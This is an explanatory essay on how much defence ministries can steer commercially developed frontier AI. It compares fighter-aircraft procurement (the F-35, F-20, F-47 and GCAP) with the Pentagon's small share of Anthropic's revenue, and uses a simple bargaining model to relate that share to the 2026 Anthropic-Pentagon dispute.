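# Military buyers and commercial frontier AI: how far defence procurement can shape a technology led by private markets

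## What gives a buyer influence over a technology

Defence procurement is the process by which governments buy equipment and services for their armed forces. In some industries, the buyer decides whether a product is made at all. A stealth fighter exists because a state ordered it. Few if any other buyers want stealth aircraft, aircraft carriers or nuclear-powered submarines, as Government Executive (2014) reported, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) pays the full development cost of many such systems. Private companies develop the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly for businesses and consumers, and these models exist whether or not a defence ministry buys them. In this market, a ministry is one customer among many.

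These models are examples of frontier AI. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines the term as the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear energy, for which European academics supplied the initial ideas. The US government built the weapons programme, and a 1954 law then opened the way for private power plants. Companies have led AI from an early stage, so commercial incentives affect which abilities they develop and which markets they serve first. CNAS lists government as one of four markets for AI companies, alongside enterprises, consumers and the companies' own internal use.

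A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, who can therefore set terms for sellers. The Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for American aerospace firms, applied the term to its own industry in *Monopsony* (1973). It wrote that the federal government had "wide-ranging powers to dictate the terms" of everything from bidding to delivery.

Technology moves between military and civilian use in both directions. Spin-off is the civilian adoption of military technology. HEC Paris' *What future spillovers will defence tech create* gives the example of the Avon jet engine, which Rolls-Royce began work on in 1945 and supplied to the military. Civil versions later powered the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Spin-on is the military adoption of civilian technology. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* (2020) describes AI and biometrics as examples, and argues that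 Pentagon reforms dating from 2014 improved the department's ability to procure and field commercial technology. However, an army can become good at adopting a product without having any say in its design.

### What a buyer may influence

A buyer may have a say in four separate matters:

- whether anyone develops the technology at all
- its direction, meaning which abilities the developers improve and for what tasks
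- the version delivered to that buyer, including modifications and the timing of updates
- the terms of use, meaning what the buyer may do with the product

A ministry that commissions a new fighter design influences all four. When it licenses an existing AI model instead, it has no say in whether the model exists, but it can negotiate for a variant that runs on a classified network or for permission to use the model in planning operations.

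Private investors can steer a technology away from military needs even when its inventor has them in mind. Bowne (2023), in the doctoral law thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, describes how a former Navy SEAL founded Shield AI to build small autonomous drones that could look inside a building before soldiers entered it. Of 30 potential investors, 29 declined, and the one who showed interest wanted a drone for taking selfies. Family and friends paid for the prototype, and the company later won a small Pentagon contract.

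Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that sellers commonly restrict where, in which industries or by whom a technology may be used, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can look for another contract. For a military user, though, both the terms and the version of the model can change after the purchase. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the problem that a vendor can alter what an armed force can decide in practice through its policies, its updates or a withdrawal of service. The risk is greatest where the model runs on the vendor's own servers.

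### Where influence comes from

The most obvious source of influence is the buyer's share of the supplier's revenue. A supplier deciding whether to accept a military demand has to consider the military's share of its own sales, which may be tiny however large the defence budget, so the budget is a poor measure of influence over any one company. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes the US military as the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion, and argues that its procurement standards affect the conduct of commercial suppliers who want its contracts. However, Carril and Duggan (2018), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, estimate that only roughly half of US defence spending goes to contracts with private firms, with most of the rest going on personnel.

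A buyer can also gain influence by funding research. A state that pays for research before any product exists can choose which problems researchers study. The Pentagon's relative influence over research has fallen. Bowne cites an estimate that government spending on technological research and development has grown by 10 percent since the early 1990s, while industry's has grown by 200 percent.

Rights to designs and data give a buyer influence because they let it change supplier. If the Pentagon holds the design of a weapon, it can give the same drawings to two manufacturers, which Government Executive calls "build to print", although it must then pay for more than one production line. A ministry that only licenses an AI model has no equivalent design to give to a second supplier.

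Armed forces also control things that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as sensor recordings from operations, results of weapons trials, and test ranges. Access to these has some value to a company that wants to build military products, but much less to one that will sell its next model mainly for writing software and answering office workers' questions.

Finally, a state can control sales to others. A manufacturer needs an export licence to sell a fighter abroad, so the home government affects its income even from foreign customers. In its *AI Principles supporting document* of October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists that advised the Pentagon, doubted that export rules would work as well for AI, because code, data and computing power were so widely available. This doubt applies better to models that anyone can download than to the frontier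 models that developers keep on their own servers.

In a passage Bowne quotes from the same document, the Board wrote more broadly that, for the first time in recent history, neither the Pentagon nor its traditional contractors "controls or maintains favorable access to the advances of computing and AI". In earlier decades the Pentagon had typically been the only or main customer for a new military technology, such as stealth or satellite navigation. The Board traced the change to the early 1980s and added that private firms still held the intellectual property, large data sets and skilled staff behind AI. This was an expert judgement made without measurements, but it concerns most of the sources of influence just described.

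### A simple bargaining condition

The inequality below is this text's own device for keeping the considerations in order. Suppose a ministry makes a demand and will end the contract if the supplier refuses. A supplier who cares about profit accepts if

M − C − L ≥ −P

where

- M is the profit from the contract
- C is the cost of complying with the demand
- L is the profit lost elsewhere because the supplier complied, through customers, staff or investors who object
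- P is the expected penalty for refusing, over and above the loss of the contract

The left side is what the supplier gains by accepting. The right side is its outside option, the best alternative if the deal fails, which here means carrying on without the contract and bearing any penalty that follows. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) give a fuller version of this idea in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. They define power as the ability to induce someone to take an action that is costly to them. In their account, the target's "participation constraint" limits this power, because the target complies only if complying leaves it no worse off than refusing. Inducements make acceptance more attractive (a larger M), and threats make refusal less attractive (a larger P).

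Two hypothetical firms each earn $100 million a year in profit, at the same margin on all their sales. One makes 90% of its sales to the military and the other makes 1%. The defence ministry demands that both remove a restriction from their product. The work would cost each firm $5 million, and the change would drive away customers who account for a fifth of its civilian profit.

| $ million a year | Firm with 90% military sales | Firm with 1% military sales |
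|---|---|---|
| M, profit from the contract | 90 | 1 |
| C, cost of complying | 5 | 5 |
| L, profit lost elsewhere | 2 | 19.8 |
| M − C − L | 83 | −23.8 |
| Smallest penalty that secures acceptance | 0 | 23.8 |

The threat of losing the contract is enough to make the mainly military firm accept. The mainly civilian firm refuses unless it expects a penalty of at least $23.8 million, almost 24 times the profit at stake in the contract. Without a penalty, it would refuse even if no angry customers left, because the change would cost $5 million to keep a profit of $1 million. It would agree if the change cost only $500,000 and nobody outside objected. A small buyer can therefore expect to get cheap changes that other customers do not mind, but will struggle to get expensive or controversial ones.

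The penalty, P, is an expected value, so the chance that it survives a legal challenge matters as much as its size. Suppose exclusion from other government-related business would cost the mainly civilian firm $60 million. If the firm sees a 50% chance that the courts will strike the exclusion down, P is $30 million and it accepts. At 70%, P is $18 million and it refuses. In August 2026 a US federal judge ruled that the Pentagon acted unlawfully when it designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk (a legal finding that bars or restricts a supplier in government procurement on security grounds), according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Such rulings give later suppliers reason to lower their estimates of P.

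L is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it changes over time. Google's employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse imagery with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. Google later returned to defence work, and Bowne concludes that most commercial AI firms are willing to sell to the Pentagon. L may be negative for some companies, if a defence contract reassures their other customers. The condition also leaves out owners who would refuse a demand on principle at any price.

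### When the buyer cannot leave

The calculation above assumed that the ministry could end the contract, which depends on its own outside option. If a rival can supply something similar within weeks, the threat to leave is believable. If the ministry has built its software, training and security approvals around one product, it faces lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is costly to replace. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) warns that when a government buys its language models, the vendor may raise prices, alter performance or suspend the service without notice.

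Even a monopsonist can become dependent on a seller in this way. *Has bargaining power flipped from government to contractor?* (2020), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, argues that the Pentagon weakened its position by pursuing a few systems that each had to perform many missions. Once the Pentagon has picked the main contractor, it has no alternative supplier and may need the programme to succeed more than the company does. The result is a bilateral monopoly, in which one buyer faces one seller and neither can easily replace the other.

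The evidence on prices is more favourable to the government. Carril and Duggan studied the wave of mergers among US defence contractors in the 1990s, when the five largest firms' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7% to 31.3%. Procurement became less competitive, and officials made more use of contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, but they found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems. They infer from this that the government's power as the main or only buyer, together with the firms' interest in future orders, kept the merged contractors from raising prices. However, they compared programmes whose contractors had merged with programmes whose contractors had not, and that comparison would not reveal a loss of bargaining power across every programme at once, as the blog post alleges.

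### The state as customer and as sovereign

A large company that buys AI has most of the forms of influence described so far. It can offer money, ask for changes and walk away. A state can also legislate, exclude a supplier from markets, compel it to do work, or take ownership of it.

American contract law has long separated the government's role as a contractor from its role as a sovereign. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a New York buyer had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department. Before the silk could leave Washington, another federal agency, the Railroad Administration, placed an embargo on silk freight. The price fell and the buyer lost $10,811.84. The U.S. Supreme Court refused him damages, quoting an older judgment on the government's "two characters". It held that the United States, when sued as a contractor, is not liable for obstruction caused by its "public and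 general acts as a sovereign". The rule covers general measures, and its wording gives much less protection to a government that singles out one supplier.

The distinction came up again in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes the judge as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Any customer could do that, but the government had gone further. It had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

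In the bargaining condition, a customer mainly affects M, and a sovereign can raise P. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a powerful state's influence over foreign firms and governments to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. The state has more direct means of influencing domestic firms, including taxation and regulation. The difference between customer and sovereign matters most when a supplier has many other customers, as AI developers do. Clayton and colleagues (2025) find that a threat to stop buying is most effective when alternative buyers are scarce. They give the example of sanctions on Russian oil and gas, which China and India weakened by continuing to buy.

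Threats can also weaken a buyer's influence before anyone carries them out. A firm that expects coercion can rearrange its business beforehand to reduce its exposure, and in the same paper Clayton and colleagues expect threats to provoke more of this than offers of help do. They write about trade between countries, but an AI company can similarly take fewer defence contracts or keep the military's share of its sales small. It will then have less to lose by refusing the next demand.

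## How governments direct the development of combat aircraft

A company that makes fighter aircraft cannot easily reduce its dependence on defence ministries, because it has hardly any other customers. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, had sales of $75.0 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual filing with the US financial regulator. The US government accounted for 72% of those sales (the Pentagon alone for 63%), and international customers, nearly all of them governments, for the other 28%. The F-35 programme brought in 27% of the total, or about $20 billion. In the bargaining condition, M is the profit from Pentagon contracts, so a Pentagon threat to M puts most of this company's income at risk.

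### The steps of a fighter programme

The F-35 is a stealth fighter with three versions: one for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically and one for aircraft carriers. The table lists the steps of a programme like the F-35's. The government makes the main decisions, but the supplier often knows more about what they will cost.

| Step | What the buyer decides | What the supplier usually knows better |
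|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Missions, performance, number of aircraft | Which combinations are feasible, and at what price |
| Competition | Who may bid, how to score bids, who wins | The weak points of its own design |
| Development | Budget, milestones, changes to the requirement | Which parts are still immature |
| Testing | The standard for passing, whether to accept the aircraft | Known faults, and the conditions that hide them |
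| Production lots | How many to order each time | Factory costs and the capacity of subcontractors |
| Upgrades | Which new capabilities come first | How each change affects the rest of the aircraft |
| Export | Which countries may buy, and which version | Foreign demand and rival offers |

The Pentagon set the F-35's original requirements in 2000. It wanted one family of aircraft to replace several older types in the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and it now plans to buy 2,470. A military customer knows which threats it expects to face, but may not foresee what hardware it will take to meet its requirements. The F-35's newer equipment needs more power and cooling than the programme originally projected, so the engine works harder and wears out sooner. Programme officials estimate that this wear has added $38 billion to the lifetime cost, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025),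 a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Boeing and Lockheed Martin each built demonstrator aircraft under Pentagon contracts, and Lockheed Martin won the Joint Strike Fighter competition in October 2001. The buyer is in its strongest position during a competition, because each bidder stands to lose decades of work. However, a competition also rewards optimism. In the month of the award, the Pentagon estimated that developing and buying the fleet would cost $233 billion. By the end of 2023, its estimate had risen to $485 billion. GAO attributes much of the growth to inadequate knowledge and to the overlap between development and production.

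The state paid for the development. The Pentagon's estimate of the cost rose from $34.4 billion in 2001 to $87.4 billion in 2023, and partner countries also contributed, including about $2 billion from the UK. The US government also owns 14.7 million of the 22.6 million square feet of floor space that Lockheed Martin lists for its aircraft division. Procurement rules require the company to disclose its cost data. The government can cancel a contract at its convenience, though it generally has to reimburse the company's costs to date and pay a profit on them.

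Money and supervision have not made such programmes fast. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for starting some rapid programmes with technology that needed more time. Army Times (2026), citing the same assessment, reported that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years across the most expensive programmes.

Testing lets a buyer check a supplier's claims about its product. The F-35's original development phase ended in March 2024, more than a decade late. The Pentagon has since cut its independent weapons testing office and ended the office's public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon expects to save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. A smaller testing office would probably have to rely more on what contractors tell it.

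The Pentagon orders aircraft in batches, or lots, so it can change the number and renegotiate the price each time. It is less able to judge how many the factory will finish. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate the company's capacity to deliver on time, which would help it decide how many aircraft to order. The contracts also paid bonuses for on-time delivery, which Lockheed Martin could still earn in part when it was up to 60 days late.

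These are the latest delivery figures the auditors have been able to publish. They finished a newer review in June 2026, but the Pentagon blocked its release for the first time in more than 20 years, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over* (2026). The Pentagon's newest estimate is $536.3 billion to develop and buy the fleet and about $1.93 trillion over its lifetime, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). Lockheed Martin delivered a record 191 jets in 2025, according to Quartr's *Lockheed Martin (LMT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

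The buyer can keep changing a combat aircraft after delivery. For Block 4, the current round of upgrades to the F-35, the Pentagon originally planned 66 new capabilities, including new weapons, radar improvements and technology to avoid collisions.

The US government also decides who else may buy the F-35. Seven partner countries and 12 other foreign customers have committed to it. About 77% of Lockheed Martin's international sales in 2025 went through the US government, which signs the contract and passes the equipment on. Western countries that want a fighter of this generation have little choice, because the F-35 is the only one available outside the United States (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*).

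### The F-20 Tigershark, a fighter without a state order

In the 1980s the American company Northrop tried to sell the F-20 Tigershark, a fighter it had developed with private money. Its predecessor, the simple and cheap F-5, had been a success, with more than 2,600 sold to 32 countries. *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987) describes what happened to the F-20.

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter prohibited the development of aircraft solely for export, and the next year he vetoed a sale of Northrop's planned fighter to Taiwan. In January 1980 he relaxed the rule to let companies develop an export fighter of intermediate capability, provided that no federal money went into it. General Dynamics made the F-16 fighter for the US Air Force, and Northrop's chief executive asked his engineers for 80% of its capability at half the cost.

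Northrop had unusual freedom because no ministry sent it detailed specifications. It chose proven components and made its subcontractors share the investment. The first aircraft left the factory in August 1982, a month ahead of schedule. By then the market had changed, because in July 1981 the Reagan administration had begun to allow exports of front-line fighters case by case. Pakistan, Venezuela and South Korea soon had permission to buy the F-16 itself.

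Many foreign air forces wanted an aircraft that the Americans also flew. Jordan, for example, would buy the F-20 only if the US Air Force or another large customer did. Northrop therefore needed a US order, which it had tried to do without. It lost a US Navy competition for 14 aircraft in 1984. In April 1985 it offered the Air Force 396 F-20s for $15 million each, when the F-16 was selling for $18 million. *Northrop in New Bid to Sell F-20 Jets*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company had already spent $800 million without government funding or purchase guarantees. General Dynamics responded with a simplified F-16 for $13.5 million. In October 1986 the Air Force decided to meet its need for 270 air defence fighters by converting F-16s it already owned. Northrop abandoned the F-20 at the end of that year, having invested about $1.2 billion and sold none.

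The US government had a decisive influence on the F-20 even though it never paid for the project. Carter's export policy created a protected market for an intermediate fighter, which Reagan's policy removed. The Air Force did not buy the F-20 but still benefited from the competition, which prompted an offer of simpler F-16s at a quarter below the going price.

The lack of a state order was one of several reasons the F-20 failed. Two of the three aircraft crashed, although investigators found no fault in them. Debt had also reduced what many developing countries could spend on arms. Martin and Schmidt also doubt Northrop's claim that the F-20 was far more reliable than the F-16. That claim rested on about 1,500 flights, none in bad weather, with hand-picked crews maintaining the aircraft. They conclude that nobody can know how good the F-20 was. Northrop stayed profitable, largely because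 of its other government contracts.

### After the contract, bilateral monopoly

Once a government has chosen a fighter, it loses much of the power it had during the competition. The Pentagon operates more than 800 F-35s and plans to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s. Only Lockheed Martin makes them, and the company could not replace the Pentagon as a customer, so the two are in a bilateral monopoly.

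The dispute over technical data shows how governments direct the development of combat aircraft. Technical data are the drawings, specifications and repair instructions for a system, and data rights determine whether the government may use them itself or pass them to another company. US rules give the government certain rights in what contractors develop with its money, but it still has to identify and obtain the data it needs, which is cheapest while companies are competing for the order. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) cites GAO's 2014 warning that critical data might become unavailable or unaffordable if the Pentagon did not consider its needs early. The Pentagon agreed to draw up an intellectual property strategy but has not fully done so twelve years later.

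In 2023 officials told GAO that many projects to improve maintenance had never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers dragged on. In 2025 GAO found that military mechanics could not repair significant corrosion without the contractor's help. The Pentagon's records were also incomplete. Cook reports that its property system had no entry for about 17,000 F-35 parts worth $1.3 billion, while the main contractors typically kept separate records of them. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, values the programme's 26 million parts at about $31 billion.

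Sustainment, which means keeping the aircraft maintained, supplied and ready to fly, has gone badly. Between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years, the share of time that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. The Pentagon meanwhile paid Lockheed Martin bonuses for readiness and the supply of parts. According to GAO, in 2021 the company could start earning the readiness bonus for the Navy's version once 7% of the aircraft were fully capable, whereas the Navy required 75%. Between 2020 and 2023 the programme paid over $114 million of about $269 million in available bonuses, while performance mostly stagnated or got worse.

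Officials gave GAO several reasons for the low targets, including that the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". In 2024 they lowered a parts supply target from 82% to 77%, partly to keep Lockheed Martin engaged in talks about the next contract. The bonus that followed was small, about $3 million on a $1.6 billion contract, but a buyer that could dictate terms would not need to pay its supplier to keep negotiating.

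Late upgrades put the buyer in a similar position, because it can refuse late or incomplete aircraft only by leaving its squadrons without them. The F-35's Block 4 upgrade depends on Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of new computing hardware and software. The Pentagon stopped accepting jets with the unfinished package in July 2023, then began taking them a year later with software good enough for training. In August 2026 the package was still not certified for combat, and some jets were arriving without a radar because the new one was late, Breaking Defense reported. The cost of Block 4 had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. The Pentagon now expects to finish a reduced version in 2031, five years after the full version was originally due.

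The armed services are partly responsible for this. The programme office itself concluded that they had bought aircraft while spending too little on spare parts and repair depots. The contract also allowed the government and Lockheed Martin to adjust readiness scores for delays that the services had caused, and GAO found the stated grounds for these adjustments valid. The government also keeps some strong powers. It can impose terms if work has begun before the two sides agree a price, and Lockheed Martin warns investors that this has happened before.

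### What the Air Force changed for the F-47

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that the service would not repeat the mistake of the F-35 program, which left essential data rights with the contractor. Boeing won the contract for the next fighter, the F-47, in March 2025. The Air Force says that this time the government controls the system architecture, the rules for how the aircraft's computers, sensors, weapons and software connect. Another company that knows these rules can design a compatible radar or program, and the Air Force can install it without depending on Boeing for every change.

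This preserves competition in the parts that need replacing most often. It does much less for the airframe, because only Boeing will have the production line and the experience of building it. The Air Force plans a first flight in 2028, so the arrangement has not yet been through the years of maintenance and upgrades in which the F-35's problems became serious.

### Shared control in the Global Combat Air Programme

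Countries that buy the F-35 from the United States have less control over it than the Pentagon does. Britain is a partner in the programme, but its defence ministry had not seen the withheld 2026 review, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). In December 2022, Britain, Italy and Japan chose to develop their next fighter together through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP).

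The three governments signed a treaty in 2023 that set up a joint agency, which manages the programme and places contracts for all of them. Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement each own a third of Edgewing, a joint venture launched in June 2025. Edgewing is the design authority for the life of the aircraft, which means it is responsible for the design and approves changes to it. It gives the manufacturing work to its three owners and other suppliers. Rolls-Royce, Italy's Avio Aero and Japan's IHI are developing the engine together.

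The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) has been a bilateral monopoly from the start, with one joint customer and one joint supplier. The British, Italian and Japanese governments accept this because each gets a share of the work and the knowledge to modify its own aircraft later, but none of them can decide alone. Italy's defence minister complained in 2025 that Britain was not sharing enough technology. Exports to other countries also required a change in Japanese government policy, which came in 2024. The aircraft is still in development, and the partners aim to bring it into service in 2035.

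### Do the same conditions hold for military drones?

States can direct the development of combat aircraft because several conditions hold at once:

- almost nobody except governments wants the product
- governments pay for most of the development, before there is anything to sell
- the state owns test ranges, secret data and some of the factories
- the home government decides who else may buy
- programmes last for decades, so the supplier cares about future orders

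AI-enabled drones are a useful test because they combine a military product with software similar to what commercial companies develop. Large combat drones meet most of the conditions that let governments direct an aircraft's development. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. These jets have no civilian market, and manufacturers need government permission to export them. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first models, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

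The condition about funding is weaker here. Anduril has raised billions of dollars from private investors and develops some products before anyone has ordered them. That resembles Northrop's gamble on the F-20, although Anduril has mainly sought to sell to the Pentagon rather than to foreign air forces. Its investors can wait for a sale, but they still ultimately depend on government buyers.

The Air Force may also avoid some of the dependence that followed the F-35 contract. It has separated the aircraft from the software that flies the mission, using an architecture that the government controls. In early 2026 it announced that software from RTX and Shield AI was running on the Anduril and General Atomics drones. If one company's software performs poorly, the Air Force can try another's in the same aircraft. Drones should also have shorter service lives than crewed fighters, which would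 give the Air Force more frequent chances to change supplier.

Small drones fit the conditions less well. Many use motors, batteries, cameras and chips made for hobbyists and phone companies. A defence ministry can specify the finished drone, but it has little influence over those components, and controls on their export are hard to enforce.

The AI in a military drone usually has a narrow job, such as holding formation, navigating without satellite signals or recognising a vehicle in a camera image. A ministry can specify that job, provide recordings to train the software and test the result on its own ranges. A general-purpose model such as Claude or the ones behind ChatGPT has no such single job, and its developer trains it for millions of users before a particular ministry decides what to do with it. A drone can use both kinds of AI. If its maker uses a general-purpose model to turn spoken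 orders into a flight plan, the ministry may control the airframe, the interfaces and the test range but still have to accept the model largely as its developer made it.

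## How much of the frontier AI market is military

The Pentagon accounts for 63% of Lockheed Martin's sales. Its direct contracts probably provide less than 1% of revenue at Anthropic, the frontier AI developer with the most detailed public figures. The military's total share of Anthropic's revenue is hard to calculate because military money also reaches the company through other firms.

### The awards of July 2025

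In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each contract. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "other transaction agreement". Such agreements fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, and the two sides largely negotiate the terms case by case.

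Over eight quarters, $200 million averages $25 million a quarter, which the table compares with Anthropic's revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took the revenue figures from the company's prospectus, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Average ceiling per quarter | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
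|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $25 million | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $25 million | 0.22% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $25 million | 0.15% |

To keep its 1.8% share, the Pentagon would have had to spend about $300 million a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the award's average quarterly ceiling. Ordinary commercial decisions now involve larger sums than the award. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, three times the award's two-year ceiling.

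The award probably matters even less to Google, which can pay for AI development out of its other businesses.

### Sales that the ceiling leaves out

The Pentagon may spend much less than an agreement's ceiling allows. By 2026 it was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so its payments under their agreement may have been well below the average in the table.

However, the ceiling leaves out several kinds of sales. CDAO listed other ways for military staff to use commercial models, including an Army service run by Ask Sage and data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon was also working with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners since March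 2025. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In each case the military is the final user, but another company may pay Anthropic.

Better estimates became available in March 2026, when Anthropic sued the government and its executives filed declarations about the business the company could lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation* gives the main figures. The head of Anthropic's public sector business put existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing business. He expected more than $500 million in 2026 from the public sector as a whole.

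Anthropic's total revenue was then running at more than $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Pentagon contracts therefore made up about 0.8% of revenue, and the whole public sector about 2.6%. Both shares are rough because the executives were trying to show how much harm the government had done, and they counted contracts that Anthropic had not yet won.

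Anthropic's chief financial officer gave a broader figure, saying that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of 2026 revenue depended solely on work for the Pentagon. Even if that meant $900 million, it would be less than 3% of the year's revenue, since Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

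OpenAI, Google and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures. CNAS reports that OpenAI earns a larger share of its revenue from consumers than Anthropic does, and that OpenAI expects businesses to supply around 40% of its revenue by 2030.

### What the Pentagon's AI budget would buy

Official totals for military AI are far larger than these contracts, but most of the money is for things other than frontier AI. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones.

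The request for 2027 was much bigger. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) lists $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Part of the 2027 request | $ billion | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training |
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Chips, data centres and portable computing units |
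| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI "pace-setting projects" | 0.5 | Automating cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

Even the drone money would only partly go on drones. About $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed air, sea and land vehicles. Another $14.4 billion would go on protecting more than 250 sites against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion on a supply network that includes leased sites and thousands of container platforms. A further $4.5 billion would pay for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together.

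The pace-setting projects, the item that most clearly involves applying AI across the Pentagon's work, make up 0.5% of the heading. The Pentagon's total spending on frontier models could be higher, because the classified item or other parts of the budget may include some. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package of "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to provide separately from the annual defence spending bills. The Pentagon asked for another $1.1 trillion through those bills.

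All these amounts are requests, and Congress can approve less. The largest AI item, the $46 billion for computing, would mostly benefit companies that make chips and build or run data centres. A model developer would gain from it only indirectly, unless it also sold computing to the Pentagon.

### Private investment in AI

Private companies are spending far more on AI than the Pentagon has requested. According to CNAS, in early 2026 the largest American cloud companies planned $660 billion of capital spending on AI data centres, more than 14 times the Pentagon's request for AI computing. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. In November 2026 it reported $115.8 billion for a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres.

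Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. But EconoTimes reports that about half of this is due after 2030, some as late as 2045, and that $213.8 billion is for deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 is $69.8 billion, which is still about 350 times the ceiling of the Pentagon award.

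Adding these private figures together could count the same dollar more than once, because Anthropic rents computing from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia. Comparing them with the military budget still shows which customers a developer has to satisfy to pay its bills. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment even if it does not use the capacity. Even if the Pentagon increased its purchases tenfold, they would cover only a small part of those obligations.

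Anthropic does not need military money to get through a bad quarter. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. It already has a large business without the Pentagon, whereas Northrop had to pay for the F-20 while it waited for a first order.

### Four markets and what they reward

Developers also have to decide which customers to design for. The four markets in the CNAS paper reward different things, and CNAS expects companies that choose the more profitable ones to have more influence over the field.

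| Market | How a developer makes money | What the market rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Large recurring subscriptions, tailored products | Higher productivity, lower costs, predictable behaviour |
| Consumer | Advertising, small subscriptions, shopping commissions, sale of data | More users who spend more time with the product |
| Government | Contracts for administration, public services, policing and defence | Reliability and, in many countries, local control |
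| Internal use | Better models, better-targeted advertising, financial trading | Whatever helps the developer's own business |

The military is only part of the government market, which also includes tax offices, health agencies and local authorities. CNAS reports that people in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market. Businesses currently use AI mostly for writing software and for back-office work such as IT support.

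Anthropic's results fit that expectation. EconoTimes reports that 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and Quartz attributes most of the company's growth to business customers. However, CNAS itself describes an enterprise-dominated market as speculative. It cites US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18% of businesses used AI at all, and notes that legal and security departments can slow adoption.

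A defence ministry's needs overlap more with some commercial markets than with others. A bank and an army both want a model that follows instructions, protects confidential data and makes few mistakes. If banks pay developers to improve these qualities, the army benefits without paying for the research. The consumer market is less helpful, since a chatbot that keeps people talking has no obvious military value. Commercial customers also have little reason to pay for a model that can interpret radar tracks or run on a damaged network near the front line. A ministry that wants such abilities has to fund them itself or find a specialist supplier.

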